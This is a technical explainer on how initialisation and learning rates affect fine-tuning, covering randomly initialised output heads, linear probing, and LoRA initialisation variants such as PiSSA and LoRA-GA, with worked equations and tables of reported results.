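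Most engineers start from a checkpoint whose developer has already decayed the learning rate. They can't undo the sharpening, but they can compensate by lowering the fine-tuning rate. A rate that worked on an earlier checkpoint of the same model may no longer be safe. Yano and colleagues recommend that developers release models pretrained without decay. A developer that also wants to offer the best base model could publish two checkpoints, one from just before decay and one from the end.

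## Fine-tuning with a randomly initialised output layer

If engineers attach a new output layer with random weights and train the whole network at once, errors from that layer alter the pretrained features before the layer has learned to use them. A lower learning rate doesn't fully prevent this. Training the new layer by itself first usually reduces the damage, but not in every setting.

This mechanism doesn't explain why ordinary language-model fine-tuning causes forgetting, because SFT predicts tokens, as pretraining does, and so keeps the pretrained output layer. In most modern language models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that layer reuses the numbers that represent the input tokens. The feature drift that Rofin and colleagues measured therefore arose without a random layer. New output layers are common in image and text classifiers, and in reward models,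 which score a language model's answers.

### How the error reaches the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed the problem in a network with two linear layers. The lower layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into a short list of features, Bx. The output layer v, often called the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

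f(x) = vᵀBx

Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at random values or at zero. For a training example with target y, let e = vᵀBx − y be the error and e² the loss. The gradients are

∂L/∂v = 2e Bx

∂L/∂B = 2e v xᵀ

One step of gradient descent on B therefore changes the features of any input z by

−2ηe (xᵀz) v

The error e is large at first because a random head makes random predictions. The features change along v, the head's weight vector, so each feature moves in proportion to its weight in the head. These weights are random at the start, so the direction in which the features first move is unrelated to the task.

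The product xᵀz measures how much the input z overlaps with the training input x. If the two are perpendicular, the product is zero and z keeps its pretrained features. With many training examples, every change to B is a combination of training inputs, so an input perpendicular to all of them keeps its features throughout training. Any other input is the sum of a part within the span of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to it, and training changes only the features of the first part.

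### Why unfamiliar inputs suffer

The same head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two numbers, y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the perfect feature, B = (1, 1). The head is then a single number v, which should equal 1. The only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 1, so training can change the first entry of B, b₁, but not the second. Training stops when vb₁ = 1.

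If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays constant, as u² − v² did in the diagonal linear network. The result then depends only on where the head started:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three networks fit the training example perfectly. The correct output for (0, 1) is also 1, but only the network whose head started at the right value produces it. The calculation assumes infinitely small steps, so lowering the learning rate can't remove the error.

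Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. If the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts at random values or zero, the error on data that extend beyond the training span stays above a positive limit at every moment of training. Stopping early therefore doesn't help. The limit grows with

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|

where v₀ is the starting head and v\* the right one. In the example, φ² is 1, 0 and 3 for the three starting values.

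### Training the output layer first

The formula is a reason to start with a better output layer. Engineers can first train only that layer while the pretrained layers are frozen, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, linear probing finds v = 1. The error is then zero, so both gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. If the pretrained features are imperfect, some error remains and fine-tuning can still improve them. Kumar and colleagues proved that the two-stage method avoids distortion, but their proof covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

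The experiments used image classifiers trained on six datasets and tested on ten sets of images that differed from the training images to varying degrees. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the four ImageNet test sets combined.

| Test set | Difference from the training images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | Same objects, another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
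| CIFAR-10.1 | Almost none | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of each category | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | New subtypes of each animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | Photos, clip art and paintings instead of sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | Satellite images of Africa and Europe instead of North America | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Four ImageNet sets | One near-copy, three harder sets | 48.1 | 58.1 | about 61 |
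| Average of all ten | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On new images of the same kind as the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, linear probing 82.9% and the two-stage method 85.7%. Full fine-tuning therefore scored 2.2 points higher than linear probing on the usual test, but 7 points lower on the shifted images.

A badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues tried six rates on most datasets and three on ImageNet, and selected one using images like the fine-tuning data. Even when they used the shifted images to choose the rate and the stopping point, the accuracy of full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

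They also found that the features of familiar images moved about 17 times less with the two-stage method than with full fine-tuning on Living-17, and more than 1,000 times less on DomainNet. Some of this reduction may come from the learning rate, because the second stage tended to work best at a lower rate than ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet, they therefore tried second-stage rates ten times lower. Testing each of several starting heads at several learning rates would separate the effect of the head from that of the rate, but they report results only at the best rate for each method.

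The linear model fits real networks only loosely. In the model, fine-tuning doesn't change the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data, but on Living-17 the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. This isn't surprising, since real photographs have a lot in common, but it means there is less of the mismatch that, in the theory, causes the errors.

Full fine-tuning also did better than linear probing on Living-17 when the pretrained features were worse (71% against 66% on the shifted images), which fits the theory. All these tests measure how well a model does the new task on unfamiliar images. Distorted features would probably hurt earlier tasks too, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test for forgetting.

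### When a well-trained head is not enough

If the head already fits the training data perfectly, there is no error left to drive changes in the features, which is a disadvantage if the features need to change. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, varied how long they trained the head before fine-tuning an image classifier. Accuracy was highest when they stopped before the head had fully converged. They also trained seven versions of a smaller network with different amounts of head training, then swapped the heads. Networks that started with little or no head training worked poorly with the other heads, so their features had changed substantially. After longer head training, the heads were nearly interchangeable.

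The two-stage method also failed to improve robustness in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compared heads that started at zero, heads from linear probing, and heads built from CLIP's own ability to match images to category names. With linear probing, the features moved less, but accuracy on shifted images was no better than with the other heads. The features of familiar and shifted images moved about equally far on average, so the mismatch described in Kumar and colleagues' theory did not appear. The head built from category names is also a good starting point without extra training, so linear probing has less to improve.

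If the new task needs a feature that pretraining never found, a head trained on the existing features gives them the wrong weights to make up for the missing one. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a network that lacks exactly one feature and found that the two-stage method doesn't reach zero test error. They proved that the network can learn the missing feature and keep the others if the output layer adjusts almost instantly while the layer below learns slowly. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to each other and that the part of the network that will learn the new feature starts with very small weights. Kumar and colleagues had tried a milder version of this on Living-17, with a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the other layers, and closed about half the gap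 between full fine-tuning and the two-stage method.

### How large the starting weights should be

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to text classifiers based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. It approximates the network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Under this approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the learning rate, the error and the size of the head's weights. The resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size, because the head scales both the gradient that reaches the features and the effect of the features on the output. Doubling the head's weights therefore halves the change in the features needed to change the output by a given amount.

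Linear probing makes the head much larger. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it increased the head's size from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left the size almost unchanged. To test whether size itself matters, Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features, whether or not linear probing had come first. In a classifier, a larger head mainly makes the predictions more confident, whereas in the example with one feature, the head had a single right value.

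That confidence can be too high. On RTE, the largest gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points with the two-stage method and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant after training, a standard correction, reduced the gaps to 14 and 26 points respectively.

Small feature changes aren't always desirable either. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied a diagonal linear network whose output weights all restart at the same size, γ. Fine-tuning uses a feature more readily when p + γ² is larger, where p depends on how strongly pretraining used that feature. Suppose p is 10 for a feature that pretraining used and 0.1 for one it didn't. With γ = 0, the sums are 10 and 0.1, so the network strongly favours the pretrained feature. With γ = 10, they are 110 and 100.1, so pretraining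 makes almost no difference.

They also tested this in an image classifier, pretraining it on 98 categories and fine-tuning it on two others. A smaller output layer gave better accuracy with an intermediate amount of fine-tuning data. Tomihari and Sato's results favour a large output layer for keeping features unchanged, while these results favour a small one for learning a new task from pretrained features. Neither study measured forgetting or reported how the best size changes with the learning rate.

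### Reward models and robots

Reward models usually consist of a pretrained language model with a random output layer that produces a single score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the original output layer alongside the new one and adds a loss for generating text:

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

The constant α sets how strongly training protects the features needed for writing text. Reinforcement learning often adds another output layer, the value head, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting this head near zero, because large random estimates make training unstable. Kumar and colleagues' formula implies that a head near zero also passes almost no gradient to the features at first. But the head grows as it learns, and the example that started at zero still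 ended with an error of 21% on the unfamiliar input.

Robotics researchers have tried a stricter remedy on models that combine a pretrained model for images and text with a new, randomly initialised module that produces movements. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks the new module's gradients from reaching the pretrained part, and trains that part to predict actions as tokens instead.

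*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li et al., 2026) tested whether blocking the gradients helps, mainly in simulated driving. Letting them through raised the average share of a route that the car completed from 60.0% to 70.3% when the pretrained part also learned to predict action tokens, and from 42.5% to 60.1% when it didn't. Blocking didn't consistently protect language ability either. When the pretrained part learned to predict action tokens, a separate model accepted 64.7% of the written explanations on ordinary scenes with blocking and 64.9% without it. When it didn't, the figures were 56.6% and 63.5%.

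These results don't show that gradients from a randomly initialised module are harmless. Training for all the models still included general questions about images, which may already have protected their abilities. Hancock and colleagues also tested only explanations of driving and ran each condition once.

They also tried a version of the two-stage method, training the new module alone for the first 100,000 of 300,000 steps. With action tokens and no blocking, the car completed 62.5% of the route, compared with 70.3% when both parts trained together from the start. Without action tokens, the two schedules performed about equally, at 60.4% and 60.1%. The two-stage schedule gave the pretrained part a third fewer training steps, which may explain the lower score.

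## LoRA's zero-and-random initialisation

LoRA adapters, like a new output layer, add weights that pretraining never set. By default, B starts at zero and A at random values, so the correction BA is zero and fine-tuning begins with exactly the base model. Starting A at zero and B at random values gives the same starting model, but the maximum stable learning rate is much lower in wide layers. Starting both at random values makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low, but not to one that is too high.

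### Why only one matrix starts at zero

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For an input x, the gradients of the two matrices are

∂L/∂B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

The gradient of B has A as a factor, and the gradient of A has B as a factor. If both matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero and the adapter never learns. If only B starts at zero, B changes at the first step and A starts to change at the second.

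When a training step changes the matrices by ΔA and ΔB, their product changes by

(B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) − BA = BΔA + ΔB A + ΔBΔA

The first term is the effect of training A alone, the second is the effect of training B alone, and the third comes from changing both at once. With B at zero and A random, only ΔB A is nonzero at the first step, because A doesn't change yet. With A at zero and B random, only BΔA is nonzero at that step. All three terms are nonzero from the second step on.

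Suppose A and B are single numbers, A starts at 0.5 and B at 0, and every step adds 0.1 to each weight that has a nonzero gradient. A's gradient is zero while B is 0, so the first step raises only B, to 0.1, and the product AB becomes 0.05. The second step raises both weights. BΔA adds 0.01 to the product, ΔB A adds 0.05 and ΔBΔA adds 0.01, which brings it to 0.12.

### How width separates the two starts

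An earlier comparison found that the two starts performed about equally, but Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) point out in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that it was unclear whether the learning rate had been tuned for each. They analysed how the adapter's output, BAx, changes as the layer's width n grows and the rank r stays fixed. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed a single training example and a single trainable adapter.

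The estimates below use the typical size of each quantity and ignore constant factors. The entries of x have size about 1, and Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η. When initialised randomly, A has entries of size about 1/√n and B has entries of size about 1.

1. At the start, each entry of Ax is a sum of n products. If A is random, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the total is about 1.
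2. A training step changes the entries of A with signs that follow the signs in x. The n changes therefore add up instead of cancelling, and Ax changes by about ηn.
3. The same step changes each entry of B by about η.
4. Each entry of BAx is a sum of only r products, so its size is roughly the size of B times the size of Ax.

If A starts random and B starts at zero, then after a few steps B is about η and Ax is about 1 or ηn, whichever is larger. At high rates the output is therefore about η²n, which stays bounded as long as η is no larger than about 1/√n. If B starts random and A starts at zero, B is about 1 and Ax is about ηn. The output is then about ηn, which stays bounded as long as η is no larger than about 1/n.

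For a layer 4,096 units wide, 1/√n is 1/64 and 1/n is 1/4,096:

| Start | Learning rate | Size of B | Size of Ax | Size of BAx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | 1/64 | 1/64 | 64 | 1 |
| A random, B zero | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 1/4,096 |
| B random, A zero | 1/64 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| B random, A zero | 1/4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These fractions can't be used directly as learning rates because they omit constants that depend on the model and the data. The theory predicts only how the limits change with width. In a layer four times as wide, the limit falls to half if A starts random and to a quarter if B does.

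Hayou and colleagues call fine-tuning stable if BAx stays bounded as the width n grows. They call it efficient if it is stable and, after the first step, the effects of training A alone and of training B alone both keep a size of about 1. Training is efficient when A is random and the learning rate is about 1/√n. However, Ax then grows with √n, which can cause numerical problems inside the adapter even though its output stays bounded. Hayou and colleagues therefore expected the best rate in practice to lie between 1/n and 1/√n.

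When B starts random, no learning rate is both stable and efficient. At the highest stable rate, 1/n, where n is the layer's width, training A changes the output by about 1, but training B changes it by only about 1/n. In a very wide layer, B effectively stays at its random starting values.

### Testing the two starts

Hayou and colleagues first tested the theory in a small network with widths from 128 to 8,192. At widths of about 512 and above, the best learning rate was higher with A random than with B random. In the widest networks, the best learning rate lay between the two theoretical scalings, as they had expected. With A random, Ax also grew much larger and the training loss was lower.

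They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with layers 1,024 units wide. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best accuracy was 90.69% with A random, at a learning rate of 8e-5, and 89.47% with B random, at 1e-5. They tried no rate below 1e-5, so the B-random start might have done better at a lower one. On QNLI, an easier task, both starts had the same best learning rate, but A random gave higher accuracy.

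The results for Llama-7B fit the theory less well. Its layers are about 4,000 units wide, so the gap between the best learning rates should have been larger than in RoBERTa. But when Hayou and colleagues trained it on the instruction dataset Flan-v2, both initialisations had the same best rate, and starting with A random scored only slightly higher on MMLU. They tried seven rates, each 1.4 to 5 times the one before, which could hide a small gap but not the 64-fold gap predicted from width alone. The constants left out of the theory must therefore matter a lot at realistic widths.

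A higher maximum rate also doesn't mean that a wider range of rates will work. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, compared the two initialisations on language and image models, doubling the learning rate at each step. With A random, doubling the best rate could make the training loss much worse or cause training to diverge. With B random, the best rates were much lower, but exceeding them did less harm. Chen and colleagues think this is because Ax no longer grows with width.

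Starting with B random could also let engineers save memory by finding a good learning rate with LoRA and then using it for full fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, a step changes every entry of W by about η, and the n changes add up, so the layer's output changes by about ηn. The highest stable rate is then about 1/n, as it is for an adapter with B random and α/r equal to 1. The best rates for the two methods also nearly matched in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. In one of their tests, LoRA needed less than half the memory of full fine-tuning.

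### Starting both matrices at random

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, asked whether either matrix needs to start at zero. They focused mainly on learning rates below the efficient scaling of 1/√n, partly because decay takes most runs through low rates.

If B starts at zero, it grows only to about the size of its steps, η. Training A then changes the output by about η × ηn, or η²n. If B starts at random values of about 1/√n, training A changes the output by about η√n. In a layer 4,096 units wide, both expressions equal 1 at a learning rate of 1/64. At a tenth of that rate, the first falls to 0.01 and the second only to 0.1. Training A therefore loses less of its effect at too low a rate if B starts at random values.

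Li and colleagues turn this into a definition of robustness. A stable and efficient set-up is robust if three things hold at all lower learning rates:

- The effect of training A does not depend on B's learning rate.
- The effect of training B does not depend on A's learning rate.
- The size of the adapter's output does not depend on A's learning rate.

They prove that robustness is greatest when the starting values of both A and B scale as n^(−1/2). The effect of training each matrix is then proportional to that matrix's own learning rate, rather than to the product of the two rates.

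The default random start already gives A entries of about n^(−1/2), but Li and colleagues count them as n^(−1), so their theorem calls for larger random values in A than the default. Their proof adds up the n products in Ax as if they never cancelled, and under that rule entries of n^(−1) give Ax the right size. Because the theory leaves the constants open, their experiments gave A and B the same variance and tried several sizes, described by β, which multiplies the default standard deviation of A.

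The definition doesn't cover learning rates above 1/√n. At those rates, the steps become larger than the starting values, and the output grows as η²n whether or not B started at zero. This kind of robustness therefore doesn't protect against the high learning rates that cause most forgetting.

If neither matrix is zero, their product adds random noise to the pretrained weights before training begins. Li and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. By default, they subtracted the starting product from the frozen weights, so the model still started exactly at the base checkpoint:

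W′ = W − (α/r)B₀A₀

Here B₀ and A₀ are the starting values. The drawback is that engineers have to add the starting product back, as well as remove the adapter, to recover the original model. Sharing one copy of the model among several adapters is also harder, since they would all need the same starting values.

The other option was to leave the noise in and let fine-tuning correct it. This made no discernible difference to accuracy on the new task until β reached about 8, when accuracy dropped sharply. The noise is proportional to β² because β scales both matrices, so at β = 8 it is 64 times as large as at β = 1. Noise that is harmless for the new task could still damage other abilities, which the experiments didn't cover.

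The main experiments trained T5-Base, a small language model, on four text-classification tasks for one epoch, with learning rates from 1e-7 to 3e-4. Starting B at non-zero values instead of zero improved accuracy by up to 10% at low rates and by about 1% near the best rate. On QNLI, with a rate of 3e-7 and β = 16, it also made training converge almost twice as fast. The gains were larger with Llama 3-8B on common-sense and arithmetic problems, again mostly at low rates.

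The largest gains came from runs that would otherwise have learned too little, at learning rates far below the roughly 1e-4 common for LoRA. An engineer who has already tuned the learning rate can expect a much smaller gain. In a later comparison of ten methods, the non-zero random start performed about as well as vanilla LoRA.

Li and colleagues measured only performance on the new task. By robustness they mean that the model still learns when the learning rate is poorly chosen, not that it keeps its earlier abilities. Hayou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues didn't measure forgetting either. The non-zero start could even increase forgetting at low learning rates, because an adapter that learns more at those rates also changes the model more.

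### Separate learning rates for A and B

When A and B share a learning rate, a rate that suits A is too low for B, because changes to A add up across n inputs while changes to B add up across only r. An earlier paper, *LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024), proposed giving B a higher rate than A.

In theory, as the width n grows, A's learning rate should scale as 1/n and B's should stay constant. Ax and B then each change by about 1 per step, so both matrices contribute to learning and Ax stays bounded. *LoRA+* defines stability more strictly than the later paper, requiring Ax as well as BAx to stay bounded. Under that definition, no single learning rate for both matrices is efficient.

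*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the imbalance with BERT, an older language model. When both matrices were trained at a learning rate of 1e-4, the magnitude of one changed rapidly while the other hardly changed. Setting B's learning rate to twice A's made training converge faster.

Engineers can fix the ratio between the two learning rates and tune only one. In the *LoRA+* experiments, this improved performance by 1% to 2% and made fine-tuning up to twice as fast. For Llama-7B trained on Flan-v2, the best unequal rates gave an MMLU score about 1.3% higher than the best equal rates. On MNLI, which is easy for that model, equal rates were nearly optimal.

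The best ratio depended on the model and the initialisation. For RoBERTa, it was about 16 with B random and between 4 and 8 with A random. For Llama-7B, it was 2 to 4. The theory implies that the ratio should grow in proportion to width, but Llama's best ratio was no higher than RoBERTa's, even though its layers are several times wider. A ratio that works for one model is therefore only a starting point for another.

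### Rank and the factor α

Adam cancels the effect of the factor α/r on the size of the gradients, so the factor changes the adapter's output without changing the steps. With A random, each entry of BAx is a sum of r products of size η²n, and the output is about

(α/r) × r × η²n = αη²n

The highest stable learning rate is therefore about 1/√(αn). If engineers keep α fixed, this limit doesn't depend on the rank r. If they raise α in proportion to r, the limit falls as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it.

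Chen and colleagues derived this rule for layers whose width and rank grow together, and their experiments broadly agreed with it. The best learning rate fell as the rank rose when α/r was constant, in most models by about half for each fourfold increase in rank. When α was fixed, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. The best rate also hardly depended on rank when B was random and α/r was constant, because the random values in B start smaller at higher ranks.

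He (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning*, found a strong effect of rank when training T5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 707 instruction tasks. The scores measure how closely the model's answers to unseen tasks overlap with reference answers:

| Rank | 1e-5 | 5e-5 | 1e-4 | 5e-4 | 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
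| 128 | 40.8 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| 512 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 0.0 |

Rank 512 gave the best score in the table, but it failed completely at 1e-3, the rate that worked best for rank 8. Some of the unstable runs produced only empty answers. Rank 512 is 64 times rank 8, so with α/r constant the rule predicts an eightfold drop in the best rate, from 1e-3 to about 1.3e-4. The best rate He found for rank 512 was 1e-4. The match may be partly luck, since the tested rates were far apart and He doesn't report α for these runs.

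Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, found the opposite trend. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on French legal texts and on mathematics, varying the learning rates of A and B separately. As the rank rose from 2 to 32, the best rate for B increased more than tenfold. Chen and colleagues also found that rank 4 tended to favour slightly lower rates when α was fixed, and their theory is least accurate at such low ranks. But the shift they found was much smaller than tenfold, so the theory doesn't fully explain the result.

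Milsom and colleagues removed most of the shift by setting the rates so that each update changed the model's output by about as much as it had at rank 2. Without such a correction, engineers who change the rank should test the learning rate again, even if they keep α fixed.

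## Adapters initialised from pretrained weights or gradients

Some variants of LoRA initialise both A and B from the pretrained weights or from the gradient on the new task. They often learn faster than vanilla LoRA at the same learning rate, partly because each training step changes the layer more. When researchers tune the learning rate separately for each variant, the best scores are usually within a point or two of each other.

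### Splitting a matrix into components

Most of these variants use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component takes the part of the layer's input that lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the uᵢ. By convention, the components are listed in decreasing order of σᵢ.

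For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values of 4 and 2, and is the sum of two components. The stronger one has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its output depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The weaker one has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its output depends only on their difference.

### What each method puts in A and B

*PiSSA* (2024) puts the r strongest components in the adapter and freezes the rest. Each of the adapter's two matrices gets the square root of each singular value, so column i of B starts at √σᵢ uᵢ and row i of A starts at √σᵢ vᵢᵀ. At rank 1, the adapter for the example matrix would start as the component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2).

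Adding this product to the original weights would count the component twice. PiSSA therefore subtracts the starting product, (α/r)B₀A₀, from the frozen matrix, as the non-zero random start does. In the example, with α/r = 1, the frozen matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both rows of the adapter are (2, 2), and their sum is the original matrix. The model initially behaves the same as the base checkpoint, but the optimiser trains numbers that already produce much of the layer's output.

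*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for this choice. Vanilla LoRA's random start produces small gradients at first, which slows learning. The strongest components are also the most significant directions in the matrix, so training them directly should converge faster. MiLoRA instead puts the r weakest components in the adapter and freezes the strong ones, so that learning the new task interferes less with the model's pretrained knowledge. This protects the strong components only at the start, because A and B can later move into the same directions and change what the layer does there.

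OLoRA instead uses QR decomposition, which writes W as the product of two matrices, Q and R. Q's columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. B starts as the first r columns of Q and A as the first r rows of R. For the example matrix at rank 1, B starts as the column (0.95, 0.32) and A as the row (3.16, 1.90). Because B's columns have length 1, A holds all the size of the product, whereas PiSSA and MiLoRA divide it equally between A and B.

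LoRA-GA starts from the new task instead. It computes the gradient G of the loss with respect to the full matrix W on a sample of the new data, and applies the SVD to G. The r strongest input directions go into A, and the output directions of the next r components go into B. To see why it uses different components for the two matrices, take α/r = 1. One small step of gradient descent then changes the layer by about

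ΔW ≈ −η(B₀B₀ᵀG + GA₀ᵀA₀)

The term with A₀ keeps components 1 to r of the gradient, and the term with B₀ keeps components r + 1 to 2r. At rank 16, the first step therefore follows the 32 strongest components of the full fine-tuning gradient. If both matrices used the same 16 components, the step would follow only those, at twice the strength. In vanilla LoRA, B₀ is zero, so the first step keeps only the part of the gradient along the r random directions in A.

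Like the non-zero random start, all four methods make it harder to share one copy of the model among several adapters. *PiSSA* describes a way to store only the change from the original model, BA − B₀A₀. This is the difference between two matrices of rank r, so it fits in an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r that can attach to the original W.

### A hidden multiplier of the learning rate

These starts leave the model's initial behaviour unchanged, but they change how far a given learning rate moves it. A layer with a single weight is enough to show this. Let

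w = w_res + ba

where w_res is the frozen part, and suppose the best value of w for the new task is 0.1 above its pretrained value. Let e be the difference between w and that best value, so that e = −0.1 at the start, and let the loss be ½e². The loss then has a curvature of 1 with respect to w.

The optimiser doesn't train w directly, however. It trains a and b, and the Hessian with respect to those two numbers has the rows

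(b², ab + e) and (ab + e, a²)

Initialising as vanilla LoRA does, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives a Hessian with rows (0, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) and a top eigenvalue λ of 1.01. Initialising as PiSSA does for a component of strength 10, with a = b = √10, gives rows (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 10) and a top eigenvalue of 19.9. The stability limit for gradient descent, 2/λ, is therefore about 2 for the LoRA initialisation and about 0.1 for the PiSSA one.

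The first steps differ in size in the same way. The gradient is eb for a and ea for b. From the vanilla start, only b moves, by 0.1η, so w also moves by 0.1η. From the other start, a and b each move by about 0.32η, and w moves by about 2η, 20 times as far. With Adam, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by η at the first step, so w moves by η from the vanilla start and by about 6.3η from the other. The ratio is smaller because Adam cancels the difference in gradient size, leaving only the difference in the size of a and b.

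At a learning rate of 1, gradient descent from the vanilla start reaches the best value in one step, while the PiSSA-like start moves w by 2.1 and badly overshoots. At 0.05, the PiSSA-like start reaches it in one step, while the vanilla start covers a twentieth of the distance. Comparing them at only one of these rates would make one start look far better, even though they do equally well when each has the right learning rate.

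These ratios depend entirely on the scales chosen for a and b:

| a | b | Top eigenvalue | First step with gradient descent, relative to a = 1, b = 0 | First step with Adam, relative to a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| √0.1 | √0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| √10 | √10 | 19.9 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A component weaker than 0.5 makes the first gradient-descent step smaller than vanilla LoRA's. Splitting a product of 10 unevenly, as 10 and 1, raises the curvature about fivefold compared with an equal split, which may be one reason OLoRA is so sensitive. In the last row, b starts at zero, as in vanilla LoRA, but the steps are still very large because a is large. The multiplier depends on the size of the starting values, whether or not they contain anything from the pretrained model.

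With Adam, adjusting the scaling factor α and the learning rate can exactly offset a change in the scale of the initial values, apart from small effects such as weight decay. Dividing both a and b by √10, multiplying α by 10 and dividing the learning rate by √10 leaves every change in w the same. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) credits John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this kind of equivalence between the initial scale, the scaling factor and the learning rates of A and B.

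The equivalence holds for the overall size of an initialisation but not for its directions. In a full matrix, PiSSA multiplies the part of the gradient that connects input direction j to output direction i by σᵢ + σⱼ, if both directions belong to components in the adapter. This multiplier is larger for components with larger singular values, so no single learning rate for vanilla LoRA would reproduce it in every direction.

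### Ten methods at their best learning rates

If an initialisation effectively multiplies the learning rate, a comparison at one fixed rate can't show which initialisation is better. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 tested vanilla LoRA at only one or two learning rates. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank.

They then compared vanilla LoRA with nine variants in their own experiments. Five change the initialisation: PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and non-zero random initialisation. The other four change the adapter's structure or the optimiser. The models had between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters, and they tested four learning rates per factor of ten, mostly between 1e-6 and 1e-3.

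All ten methods reached similar scores. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, the best method beat the worst by 0.84 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The comparison on the other models covered vanilla LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, the non-zero random start and DoRA, a variant that learns the size and direction of the weights separately. On mathematics, the gap between the best and worst of these was 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. On programming, it was 1.75 points for Llama-2-7B.

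Their results for Gemma-3-1B show how a fixed rate can mislead. The table gives the average accuracy on two mathematics tests at a batch size of 64:

| Start | 2e-5 | 2e-4 | 3.6e-4 | 6.3e-4 | 1.1e-3 | 3.6e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LoRA | 9.1% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| MiLoRA | 11.3% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 5.0% |
| PiSSA | 13.7% | 20.7% | 20.6% | 19.1% | 15.5% | 5.8% |

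PiSSA scores 4.6 points higher than vanilla LoRA at a learning rate of 2e-5, a relative improvement of 50%, but 4.3 points lower at 1.1e-3. The two methods' best scores differ by 0.2 points.

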